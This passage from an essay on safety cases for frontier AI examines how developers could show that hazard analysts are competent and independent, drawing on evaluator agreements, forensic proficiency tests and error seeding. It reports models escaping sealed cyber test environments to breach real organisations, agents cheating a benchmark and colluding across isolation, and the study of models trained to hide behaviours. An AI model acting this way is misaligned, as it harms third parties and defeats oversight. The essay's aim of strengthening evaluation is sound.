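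Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to reconcile with independence. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

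Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic financially, so the arrangement may meet Anthropic's definition as worded. But a firm can want to keep a client even if it doesn't depend on that client. QinetiQ's relationship with the Ministry of Defence raised the same concern.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms are narrower than those of METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

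| Evaluator and company | Subject | People, time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with employee-like access | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | More limited access | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and training data | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
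| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with selected models and safety case documents | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR has a separate agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and its task includes looking for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. This is close to a second, independent search for hazards, though OpenAI acknowledges that it is less extensive than METR had proposed.

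Transluce's task is even closer to the completeness claim. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and their coverage is the range of behaviour they would detect. Examining coverage therefore means looking for behaviour the tests would miss. Six weeks is a short time for that, but the two organisations hope to follow it with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

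Apollo will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests don't draw it out of the models.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These four claims are specific enough to be false, which makes Apollo's competence easier to judge than competence at "AI safety". However, Apollo can confirm all four without looking for hazards unrelated to subversion.

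The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. A safety case shouldn't count outsiders as independent reviewers just because they help a developer understand its model, though that help may well make the model safer.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots in which the assessors can't read the company's internal messages on Slack and can talk to only some of its staff. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI presents them as an early phase, so the access may improve.

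Limits on conversation matter because employees often know about hazards that no document mentions. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule keeps rumours out of the findings, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of a public report if Apollo can't establish it independently.

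Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which could keep evaluators from learning about hazards that staff know of.

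### What the White House accord and the EU code require

Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by Formosa Deportiva. The signing did not settle who would pay these outsiders, what access they would have or whom they would report to.

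The word "or" lets companies choose between an auditor, who typically checks whether a company did what it promised, and an evaluator, who tests the model. OpenAI describes its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, which is plausible even though none of the four assessors audits the company's conduct. A reader who sees that M's developer complied with the accord would still not know whether anyone outside the company had examined the hazard analysis.

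The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about people. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. The code gives three indications of suitable expertise:

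- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having developed a published, peer-reviewed or widely used method of evaluating the risk
- three years of applied experience in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience from a neighbouring field if the relevant one is new

The second is the most demanding, because the person must have produced something that other specialists accepted or use. The first and third are the kind of credentials that Generowicz distinguishes from competence. The allowance for new fields is sensible, but relevant experience is hardest to judge in those fields.

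The code also requires qualified, independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already passed such an assessment, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is realistic in a field with few evaluators, but it means that a model could reach the market without outside evaluation because the necessary expertise was scarce. That scarcity is also a reason to doubt the developer's own analysis.

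These requirements cover the people who evaluate risks, but somebody must identify the risks first. The code lists four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others. The code's drafters therefore wrote part of each signatory's hazard list, and their competence matters as much as that of the developer's staff.

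### Security tests that reached real organisations

Events in 2026 showed that evaluators can overlook hazards in their own tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had reached the internet from cybersecurity test environments that should have been offline, and had then broken into the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. One model had also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

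Testing a model's ability to hack requires at least two skills. One is getting the model to show how well it can attack a system, which may involve weakening the model's safeguards. The other is making sure it can't attack anything outside the test. Kahneman and Klein would call this fractionated expertise, since a person may have the first skill and lack the second. A CV that lists years of offensive security work is good evidence of the first skill.

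The misconfiguration also makes the test results harder to interpret. A safety case might cite such a test as evidence of what a model can do in a sealed environment with simulated targets. If the environment was connected to the internet, the model faced a different task, and the results may not be appropriate evidence for that claim even if the evaluators recorded everything correctly.

In response, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, strengthened its own evaluation systems, and set new requirements for outside organisations that run high-risk tests. It has since resumed external evaluations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The changes for both its own staff and outsiders suggest that Anthropic didn't regard the failure as only a contractor's mistake, though they don't establish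 how responsibility was divided.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's August 2026 report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The two incidents had different causes, but in both, capable specialists had trusted barriers that failed.

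A test that goes wrong at least gives quick, clear feedback, which hazard analysts rarely get. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability helps here because a second team that reruns a test might notice a connection that the first team missed.

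### Who decides which hazards count

Research on safety cases for frontier AI has focused mostly on arguments and tests, and less on the people who identify the hazards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare this research with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They find that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without many of the methods behind it, and call for specialists in safety assurance and in frontier AI to work together more closely.

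One published template gives evidence for the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Someone trained in safety argument would probably have noticed the gap, while a security specialist would be better at judging the evidence. A team analysing M therefore needs both kinds of expertise. Anthropic's definition of expertise, which concerns frontier models and their evaluation, covers only the second.

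Feakins and colleagues also object that safety cases for AI tend to begin when a model is nearly ready for release. They argue that engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. On this view, hazard analysts should start work before training, when a developer can still change the data or the method. Unlike pre-release testers, embedded evaluators could help with this if they arrive early enough.

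Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments from organisational culture and training are relevant only to systems with low capabilities. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the organisation behind a model matters more as models become more capable, because people need to be more careful with a powerful system that they can't fully understand. Both positions have some merit. Good habits can't substitute for evidence about a model that could evade its tests, but people still have to design those tests and decide whether to trust the results.

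Feakins and colleagues ask who decides which hazards belong on the list, and this is their most important question for the personnel claim. Their example is goal misspecification, where a developer trains a model towards a goal that differs from the intended one. An influential framework for AI safety cases, by Clymer and colleagues, concentrates on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification becomes a hazard only when it could reach that threshold, and who should decide.

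Technical competence alone can't settle which harms an analysis should cover. A biologist may be the best person to judge whether M could help somebody make a pathogen, but has no special authority to decide whether psychological harm to users should count. Competent analysts could list every catastrophic hazard and omit every harm below the severity threshold, and the list would be complete only by the developer's definition. A regulator who reads that M's list is complete therefore has to know who chose the threshold and whether the people exposed to the excluded harms had any say in it.

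### Letting language models play the experts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose replacing some of the experts with language models. They are responding to a common complaint that outsiders find it hard to trust a developer's probabilities when these come from private judgement. They adapt the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and revise their estimates over several rounds. In the adapted version, all the panel members are large language models.

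The approach is attractive mainly because other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. A human panel can't forget its first discussion and start again, and its members may not want to explain themselves in public. Barrett and colleagues think the approach is worth investigating but don't claim to have shown that it is accurate.

Reproducible answers can still be wrong. If the models were trained on much the same text, they may share the same mistakes, and their agreement after several rounds would be weak evidence. Replacing people with models also turns the personnel claim into one about the models' competence, which a developer would have to support with something other than CVs. Cooke's calibration questions could provide that support, as long as the answers were not in the training data.

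The procedure assigns probabilities to claims that somebody has already written, so it doesn't identify missing hazards. Barrett and colleagues rely on people for that. They consider blind spots inevitable when developers assess their own systems, and recommend including outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the argument.

Barrett and colleagues also calculate how much confidence each part of an argument needs. Their example is a fragment of a cybersecurity case with seven components, all of which must be true, so 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They doubt that developers could reach such levels, particularly for judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more components. If one of the seven were the claim that the hazard list is complete, and a reviewer had 85% confidence in it, confidence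 in the whole would fall to about 81% (0.85 × 0.993^6), even with the other six at 99.3%.

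## Evidence that could back the claim for a frontier AI model

M's developer needs more than a sentence about "competent, independent people" to give a reviewer even 85% confidence in M's hazard list. The developer can use that sentence as a goal in the safety case if the sentence is falsifiable and the developer supports it with evidence.

As in Graydon's version of the insulin pump argument, the hazard analysis report is evidence for an explicit goal, here "M has no serious hazards other than those on the list". The confidence argument attached to the report has this top goal, P:

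"The people who analysed M were able to find serious hazards in the areas defined here, had the means to look for them, and were free to report what they found."

A context box beside P only defines the version of M, the tools it can use, the hazard areas, and how bad a harm must be to count as serious. The strategy below P divides the argument into ability, means and freedom to report. Six sub-goals follow, each with one circle of evidence.

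Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend a similar arrangement. Their safety argument cites evidence that a competent team performed the hazard analysis by accepted practice, and leaves the details in other documents. This keeps the argument's diagram readable, but a reviewer can easily read only the diagram and skip those documents.

Each item of evidence should answer a particular defeater. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) describes confidence as the absence of doubt and says that confidence increases as an author eliminates defeaters.

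The next table applies this to P.

| Sub-goal | Evidence | Defeater it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hazard area had an analyst who has worked on it | A table matching analysts to areas, with gaps named | Nobody on the team knew the subject | How good the analysts are, and any area missing from the table |
| The team can find a model's failures without knowing them beforehand | A blind test on an earlier model | The team knows the subject but overlooks hazards | Kinds of failure never seen before |
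| The team's past lists included most of the incidents that followed | Dated predictions, compared with incidents | The team does well in tests but not at work | Hazards that have yet to cause an incident |
| The team had the right version of M and enough time | Logs of access and hours | They examined the wrong thing, or barely looked | What they did with the time |
| Nobody with an interest in M's release could suppress or punish an unwelcome finding | Contract terms, pay and publication rights | They had a reason to keep quiet | Informal pressure and shared training |
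| Their findings changed the list or the model | A register of dissent | The developer ignored them | Objections that nobody raised |

### Who covered which hazards

Matching analysts to hazard areas costs almost nothing. An invented table for M might contain these rows.

| Hazard area | Who covered it | Named gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into networks | Two people who test company networks for a living | Neither has worked on industrial control systems |
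| Help with biological weapons | A virologist | Nobody knows how people obtain controlled materials |
| Acting against operators' instructions | A researcher who wrote tests of this for an earlier model | M's developer still uses her tests, so she is partly checking her own work |
| Harmful manipulation | Nobody | The whole area |

The last column is the most useful. Any developer can describe its staff favourably, but few would publish the bottom row unless it were true. Once the developer has written that row, it can hire someone to fill the gap or record an assurance deficit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* using subcontractors and consortia when a single auditing organisation lacks the necessary expertise.

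### A blind test on an earlier model

Suppose that the developer released an earlier model, K, and that people have since discovered 24 serious failures in it. The developer could use K to test M's analysts:

1. Somebody outside the team assembles the documents and test results that existed before K's release, and restores access to K as it then was.
2. That person removes every trace of the 24 failures and seals a list of them.
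3. The team analyses K for a fixed time and submits a hazard list of limited length, so that it can't score well by listing everything imaginable.
4. Two scorers, working separately, compare the submission with the sealed list under rules written in advance.

If the team finds 18 of the 24, its score is 75%. The score is only an estimate of the team's underlying success rate, because another 24 failures would have produced a different figure. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, the Wilson method, is

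(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the score, n is the number of failures and z is 1.96. With p at 0.75 and n at 24, this is (0.830 ± 0.191)/1.160, or about 55% to 88%. The result is therefore compatible with a team that finds little more than half of such failures and with one that finds seven in eight.

More failures would narrow the interval, but slowly. Finding 72 of 96 gives an interval of about 65% to 83%, and few models will have 96 well-documented serious failures. Even finding 24 out of 24 gives a lower limit of about 86%, and at that rate a team would seldom find all of 20 hazards.

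The calculation also treats the 24 failures as independent. If they came from eight causes with three failures each, and the team found either all or none of the failures from each cause, the evidence would be six successes out of eight. The interval would be about 41% to 93%.

Whether 18 is a good score depends on how less competent analysts would do. Suppose that a competent team finds 80% of such failures and an incompetent one finds 50%. A score of 18 is then about 19 times as likely from the competent team, enough to raise a reviewer's belief in the team's competence from 50% to 95%. But if an incompetent team would find 70%, a score of 18 is about 0.97 times as likely from the competent team, so it is almost no help in telling them apart. The developer should therefore give the same test to a comparison group without the claimed expertise. If software engineers with no background in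 AI safety find 17, either the failures were obvious or the documents contained hints.

The test gives little information about failures of a kind never seen before, because someone eventually discovered every item on the sealed list. Some items may have been new in kind when they were discovered, and the scorers should report those separately. If there were four and the team found one, the interval for that group would be about 5% to 70%. K's failures also can't test for hazards that come from abilities only M has.

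A more practical difficulty is that analysts may already have access to the answers. People qualified to analyse M have probably read about K's best-known failures. An AI assistant may also have the reports in its training data, so an analyst who uses it could get the answers without realising. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) addresses this problem in tests of models. It recommends using private or newly built tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A similar check for people would be to ask the analysts beforehand what they know about K, then drop any failures they already know about from the score. Dropping eight of the 24 would shrink an already small sample, so failures that the developer never made public are the best material.

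### Lessons from laboratories

Forensic laboratories need regular proficiency tests to keep their accreditation, but the results of such tests can mislead. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines tests in which firearms examiners decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet. Error rates on one major supplier's tests were generally 1% or less, and examiners cited their scores in court. But the tests were fairly easy by design, and the supplier's president acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

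In 2023 the supplier issued a harder proficiency test. None of the four questioned bullets came from the gun under examination, and one came from an obviously different type of gun. On the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false matches. Scurich and Albright compare a proficiency test to a calibration check on an instrument, where failing invalidates any claim of accuracy but passing doesn't guarantee it.

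A developer that pays for a test of its own analysts has an interest in making it easy. An outside body should therefore choose the failures used in the test and change them each time, since a team that trains on old tests will get better at those particular tests. A comparison group also shows when a test has become too easy.

Scoring rules can also hide weakness. The firearms supplier accepted "inconclusive" as a correct answer in 2023, and nearly half of the answers on the three harder bullets were inconclusive. A hazard analyst can similarly earn credit by writing "M may behave unexpectedly", which matches any failure. The rules should give credit only for entries that describe how the harm would come about. Even then, scorers will disagree about which entries match. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the lists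 of two matched teams at an anticoagulation clinic. Two researchers separately judged which risks were the same. Their initial agreement was only moderate, and they had to add a category for partial matches.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, which describes an exercise in identifying an unknown poison, mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories suspend other activities to concentrate on test samples. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this by putting mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 such cases between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions, although they answered "inconclusive" for 74% of the pairs that came from different guns.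 Their experience ranged from 5.5 to 23 years and made no significant difference, but an effect would have been hard to detect with only 11 examiners and no outright errors.

M's developer could try the same thing by letting an outsider plant a flaw in the material for a routine analysis. The outsider would have to reveal the flaw before anybody decided whether to release M. This would test more than the analysts' ability, because a manager who removed the finding from the report would fail too. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) gives testing the entire quality management system as an advantage of Houston's programme.

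A particular team still needs to be tested even if its field performs well on average. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* covers 150 laboratories that test for inherited disorders of metabolism. Performance was satisfactory overall in the United States, but a minority of laboratories made most of the errors, and results were worse when the signs of disease were subtle.

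### Planted flaws

Planting flaws also solves the problem of leaked answers, since nobody can have read about a flaw that someone created last week. Software engineers call this error seeding and use it to estimate how many real errors an inspection has missed. Suppose that somebody plants 20 errors in a program, and inspectors find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the inspectors have found 75% of both, so

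estimated real errors = 30 × 20 / 15 = 40,

and ten remain. This is capture-recapture with the planted errors as the first catch, so it needs no second team. But it does need planted errors that are as hard to find as real ones.

That condition is hard to meet for AI models, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. The auditors in their main experiment were AI agents. Each agent was told that there was something to find and had ten guesses. The agents succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best of the additional tools.

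Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on models trained on documents that described the behaviour, depending on the method used to train them not to confess. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared with the more effective training against confession. A developer could therefore, perhaps unintentionally, raise its analysts' score considerably by planting flaws in a way that makes them easier to find.

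The agent's success also depended on the kind of flaw. Using ordinary chat, it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it also had summaries from an automated testing tool, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. An overall score can hide such differences, which is another reason to report results by kind of hazard.

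AuditBench is a precedent for the design of a test, but it provides no direct evidence about human analysts. It also covers only part of their job, since a hazard can come from how people use M even if nobody has trained a flaw into it.

### Predictions compared with later incidents

To build a prediction record, analysts date and seal their hazard list before each release, and somebody later compares it with what went wrong. This requires no artificial tests. Hospitals have made similar comparisons for failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists how each step of a process could fail.

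Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe a team of oncologists, physicists and radiographers that listed 36 ways lung radiotherapy could go wrong at a British hospital. Staff had reported 38 relevant incidents over two years, and the list covered 25 of them. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite a similar study by Yang and colleagues of another radiotherapy technique. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* reports a comparison for two antibiotics.

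| Subject of the analysis | Incidents | Already on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Another radiotherapy technique | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| Two antibiotics | 22 | 13 | 59% |

Together that is 58 of 93, or 62%, from people analysing familiar work in their own field. The figure may be unfair to them, because the incidents the two radiotherapy teams missed were mostly minor. But the lung team studied a service that was already running, so its members may have known about some of the incidents, which would make prediction look easier than it is.

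Most of the misses were delays or omissions. Of the 13 that the lung team missed, six were delays, three were scheduling problems and two were scans that nobody took. Of the nine missed for the antibiotics, seven were omitted doses. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their team had concentrated on wrong actions and largely overlooked delays and failures to act. M's analysts could easily do the same by listing harmful things M might do and forgetting, for example, that a monitoring system built on M might fail to raise an alarm. The team can spot such a habit in a prediction record and then add a row for it to the table of hazard areas.

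The record can be simple to keep. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot scheme in which a safety officer compared reports of apparently new problems with the existing list of failure modes. For M, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of each sealed list, a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed the file. The developer could then keep the list private at first, and outsiders could later confirm that it was unaltered.

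The record has weaknesses that a blind test lacks. If the team predicts a hazard and engineers remove it, no incident follows, so the team gets no credit. Incidents that nobody notices or reports don't count against the team either. The people who made the team's best predictions about K may also have left, so a reviewer should check how many of the same analysts worked on M.

### Access, pay and disagreement

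None of this shows that the analysts did the work properly on M itself. An access log should list the version they examined, its tools and safeguards, the dates, and each person's hours. It should also separate what they checked themselves from what the developer told them. Brundage and colleagues include this distinction in their four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think that current practice reaches the first level at best, and that the top two are not yet feasible.

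The log should also record computing budgets. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. Analysts who report that M couldn't break into a network may have found only that it couldn't do so within the token budget they tested.

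Staff hours are harder to interpret. The lung radiotherapy analysis took 29.5 hours of staff time, while another radiotherapy team that Gilmore and Rowbottom cite spent 258 hours and listed 409 failure modes. The two analyses differed in scope and detail, so neither number is a target, but six logged hours for the whole of M would clearly be too few.

Contracts are evidence about what analysts could safely say. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. But assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the excerpted terms make both their work and the agreement's terms confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. If a report produced under such terms contains no criticism,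 readers can't tell whether the assessors had any, so the developer of M should publish its terms in full, including who can end the contract. Brundage and colleagues would also require assessors to disclose financial relationships and use standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

A register of dissent shows whether the analysts used their freedom to object. For each objection, it would record who raised it and when, how the developer replied, what changed, and whether the objector accepted the outcome. The last item matters most, because a developer can declare any objection resolved without the objector's agreement.

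The closest public example concerns gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released. Outside assessors reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining it. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Some recommendations changed the final procedure. But OpenAI wrote the record itself, and an assessor who still disagreed would have needed somewhere to say so. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators write a "sentencing statement" giving their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision, and this statement could also include unresolved objections.

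An empty register could mean that the analysis was excellent or that nobody dared to object. How the developer collects objections affects which is more likely. Scurich and Albright cite a study of firearms casework in which the odds that a second examiner disagreed were five times higher when that examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher status. M's analysts should therefore write down their objections before the lead analyst gives an opinion.

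### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of outsiders

Publishing some of this evidence would help attackers, since a list of K's undisclosed failures could show them how to exploit similar ones in M. UK AISI, the British institute behind the cyberattack test, summarises advice from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should state their purpose and methods clearly but withhold dangerous details and anything that could contaminate later tests. The developer of M could publish the score, the number of failures of each kind and the scoring rules, and let a government institute inspect the individual failures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, also suggests keeping questions or answers private to protect the test.

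This takes considerable staff time, but a large developer could manage it. Suppose five analysts each spend ten days on K, a comparison group of five does the same, and preparation and scoring take another 30 days. The total is 130 working days, or 26 person-weeks, close to the 27 that METR spent estimating how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. A small nonprofit evaluator could hardly spare that much time for every client. Houston spread the work out, with a target of about one mock firearms case a month, roughly 5% of the section's output.

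The shortage of experts without ties to developers is harder to solve with money. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. These are sensible, but in a small field they could exclude many of the people who know most about how models fail. A compromise is to require that people with no ties to the developer choose the withheld failures, hold the answers, score the results and keep the register. Former employees could still search for hazards, which takes more specialised knowledge, if the developer disclosed their history.

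Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, though still dependent on the industry. If the companies also ran the fund, an evaluator known for harsh findings might reasonably worry about losing future grants.

### Which evidence should move a sceptic most

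The six items differ in how much a good result should raise a sceptic's belief in P and how much a bad result should lower it. The percentages in the next table are invented, but the order reflects the reasons given below. Each row shows the effect of one item alone on a reader who starts with a 50% belief in P.

| Evidence | Good result if P is true | Good result if P is false | Belief after a good result | Belief after a bad result |
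|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Prediction record | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Register of dissent | 70% | 35% | 67% | 32% |
| Logs of access and hours | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Table of analysts and hazard areas | 95% | 75% | 56% | 17% |
| Contract terms, pay and publication rights | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

The blind test ranks first because weak analysts would struggle to pass it, provided that an outsider sets it and a comparison group shows that it is difficult. It also tests the current team. A prediction record is more realistic and would rank first if it covered many releases by the same people, but no team can yet have a long record on models like M. Until then, a record will cover only a few incidents and staff may change, so a team could more easily get a good record by luck.

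The register of dissent is the only one of the six kinds of evidence that shows how the analysts' findings affected M. It ranks third because the developer usually writes it and could fill it with minor objections that were easy to accept. One entry showing that an analyst delayed the release would be stronger evidence than many entries that only corrected wording.

Like credentials, the other three items are mainly useful for ruling out weak claims. Most developers could produce a respectable access log whether or not their analysts were any good, so having one adds little support. The claim is much weaker without one, because even brilliant analysts can't find hazards in a version they never saw. In the invented figures, a bad access log lowers belief in the claim further than a failed blind test does. Contract terms come last because they remove a motive for analysts to stay silent but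 don't show that they found anything worth reporting.

The six items are not independent, because the developer supplies most of the records and the same analysts appear in all of them. If they were independent, good results on all six would multiply the odds of P by about 46 and raise belief in P from 50% to 98%. Given the overlap, a sceptic's belief should stay well below 98%. Having an outsider repeat the blind test would give the sceptic stronger evidence than another document from the developer.
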